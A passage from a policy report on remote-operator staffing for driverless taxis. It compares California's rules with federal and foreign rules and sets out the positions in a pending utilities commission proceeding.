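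Companies could publish how long vehicles wait for a remote operator without revealing how often they request help. A city could learn most of what it needs to know from the 95th-percentile wait in the worst quarter-hour of each month and the peak share of the fleet stopped for more than 120 seconds. Competitors would learn little from either figure, so it is hard to see how the trade secret argument could justify withholding them too.

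### Federal law and other countries

According to Markey's report, there are no federal standards for remote assistance, including how many operators a company needs. The bill the senator announced in March covers operators' location and qualifications. Those are worth regulating, but a fleet with too few operators will stand still even if all of them are in the United States and have American licences.

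NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, but a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything would presumably not appear in those reports. For nearly a decade the agency has also encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, but the law firm Covington notes that these tend to be general descriptions of the product.

Federal law could also weaken California's rules. Covington thinks equipment requirements, such as the voice link for emergency officials, may conflict with NHTSA's authority over vehicle design. This objection should be weaker against a rule on how quickly staff must answer, because that rule governs the company's operations. The California Teamsters union has threatened to sue over the rules, and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

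Other countries have put more of the operator's duties into law. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and switch it off. If the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay. The act sets no number of vehicles per supervisor, but this duty implies some limit, because one person cannot contact the passengers of 30 stopped vehicles without delay.

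Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 2023 if the company gets a permit and appoints a supervisor, who may work remotely. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing companies as "operators", which are responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during journeys when nobody on board is in charge. Neither approach depends on a fixed ratio of vehicles to remote staff.

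China used to require roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles. Under that rule, the hypothetical fleet in this report would have about 267 operators, almost four times as many as it needs in a blackout. A rule this strict prevents a shortage but removes most of the savings from driverless taxis. It probably wouldn't have helped in Wuhan, because a shortage of operators doesn't seem to have caused the problem there.

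### The dispute before the utilities commission

The DMV's new rules leave the utilities commission's requirements unchanged, as Covington points out. The commission is considering its own changes in proceeding R.25-08-013, in which Waymo, Tesla and San Francisco had filed comments by mid-February 2026.

Waymo says the blackout raises no issue for this rulemaking, and its position has some merit. The company has changed how its vehicles handle dark signals, the DMV has dealt with the hotline, and a detailed staffing rule could be out of date within a year if better software reduces requests.

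Koopman wants regulators to ask for proof that a company can handle a larger emergency, such as an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who did the research on drone and missile operators, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup capacity.

Koopman's demand is easier to turn into a rule because it lets each company choose how to meet it. A company might pass a test by employing more operators or by having its vehicles pull over and wait at the kerb. Cummings's demand is more expensive if it means employing standby operators, since staffing 60 spare seats would cost the hypothetical fleet about forty times as much as parking its vehicles during blackouts. Requiring enough backup operators to keep the whole fleet in service would make little sense.

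Waymo's argument would be stronger if its fixes covered fireworks traffic and floods as well as dark signals. The DMV's rules set no limit on how long a vehicle may stand in a junction waiting for an operator. The commission is well placed to address this because it already defines a stoppage event and receives the reports. It could publish the figures for each city and require a company to pass a surge test before adding several hundred vehicles there.
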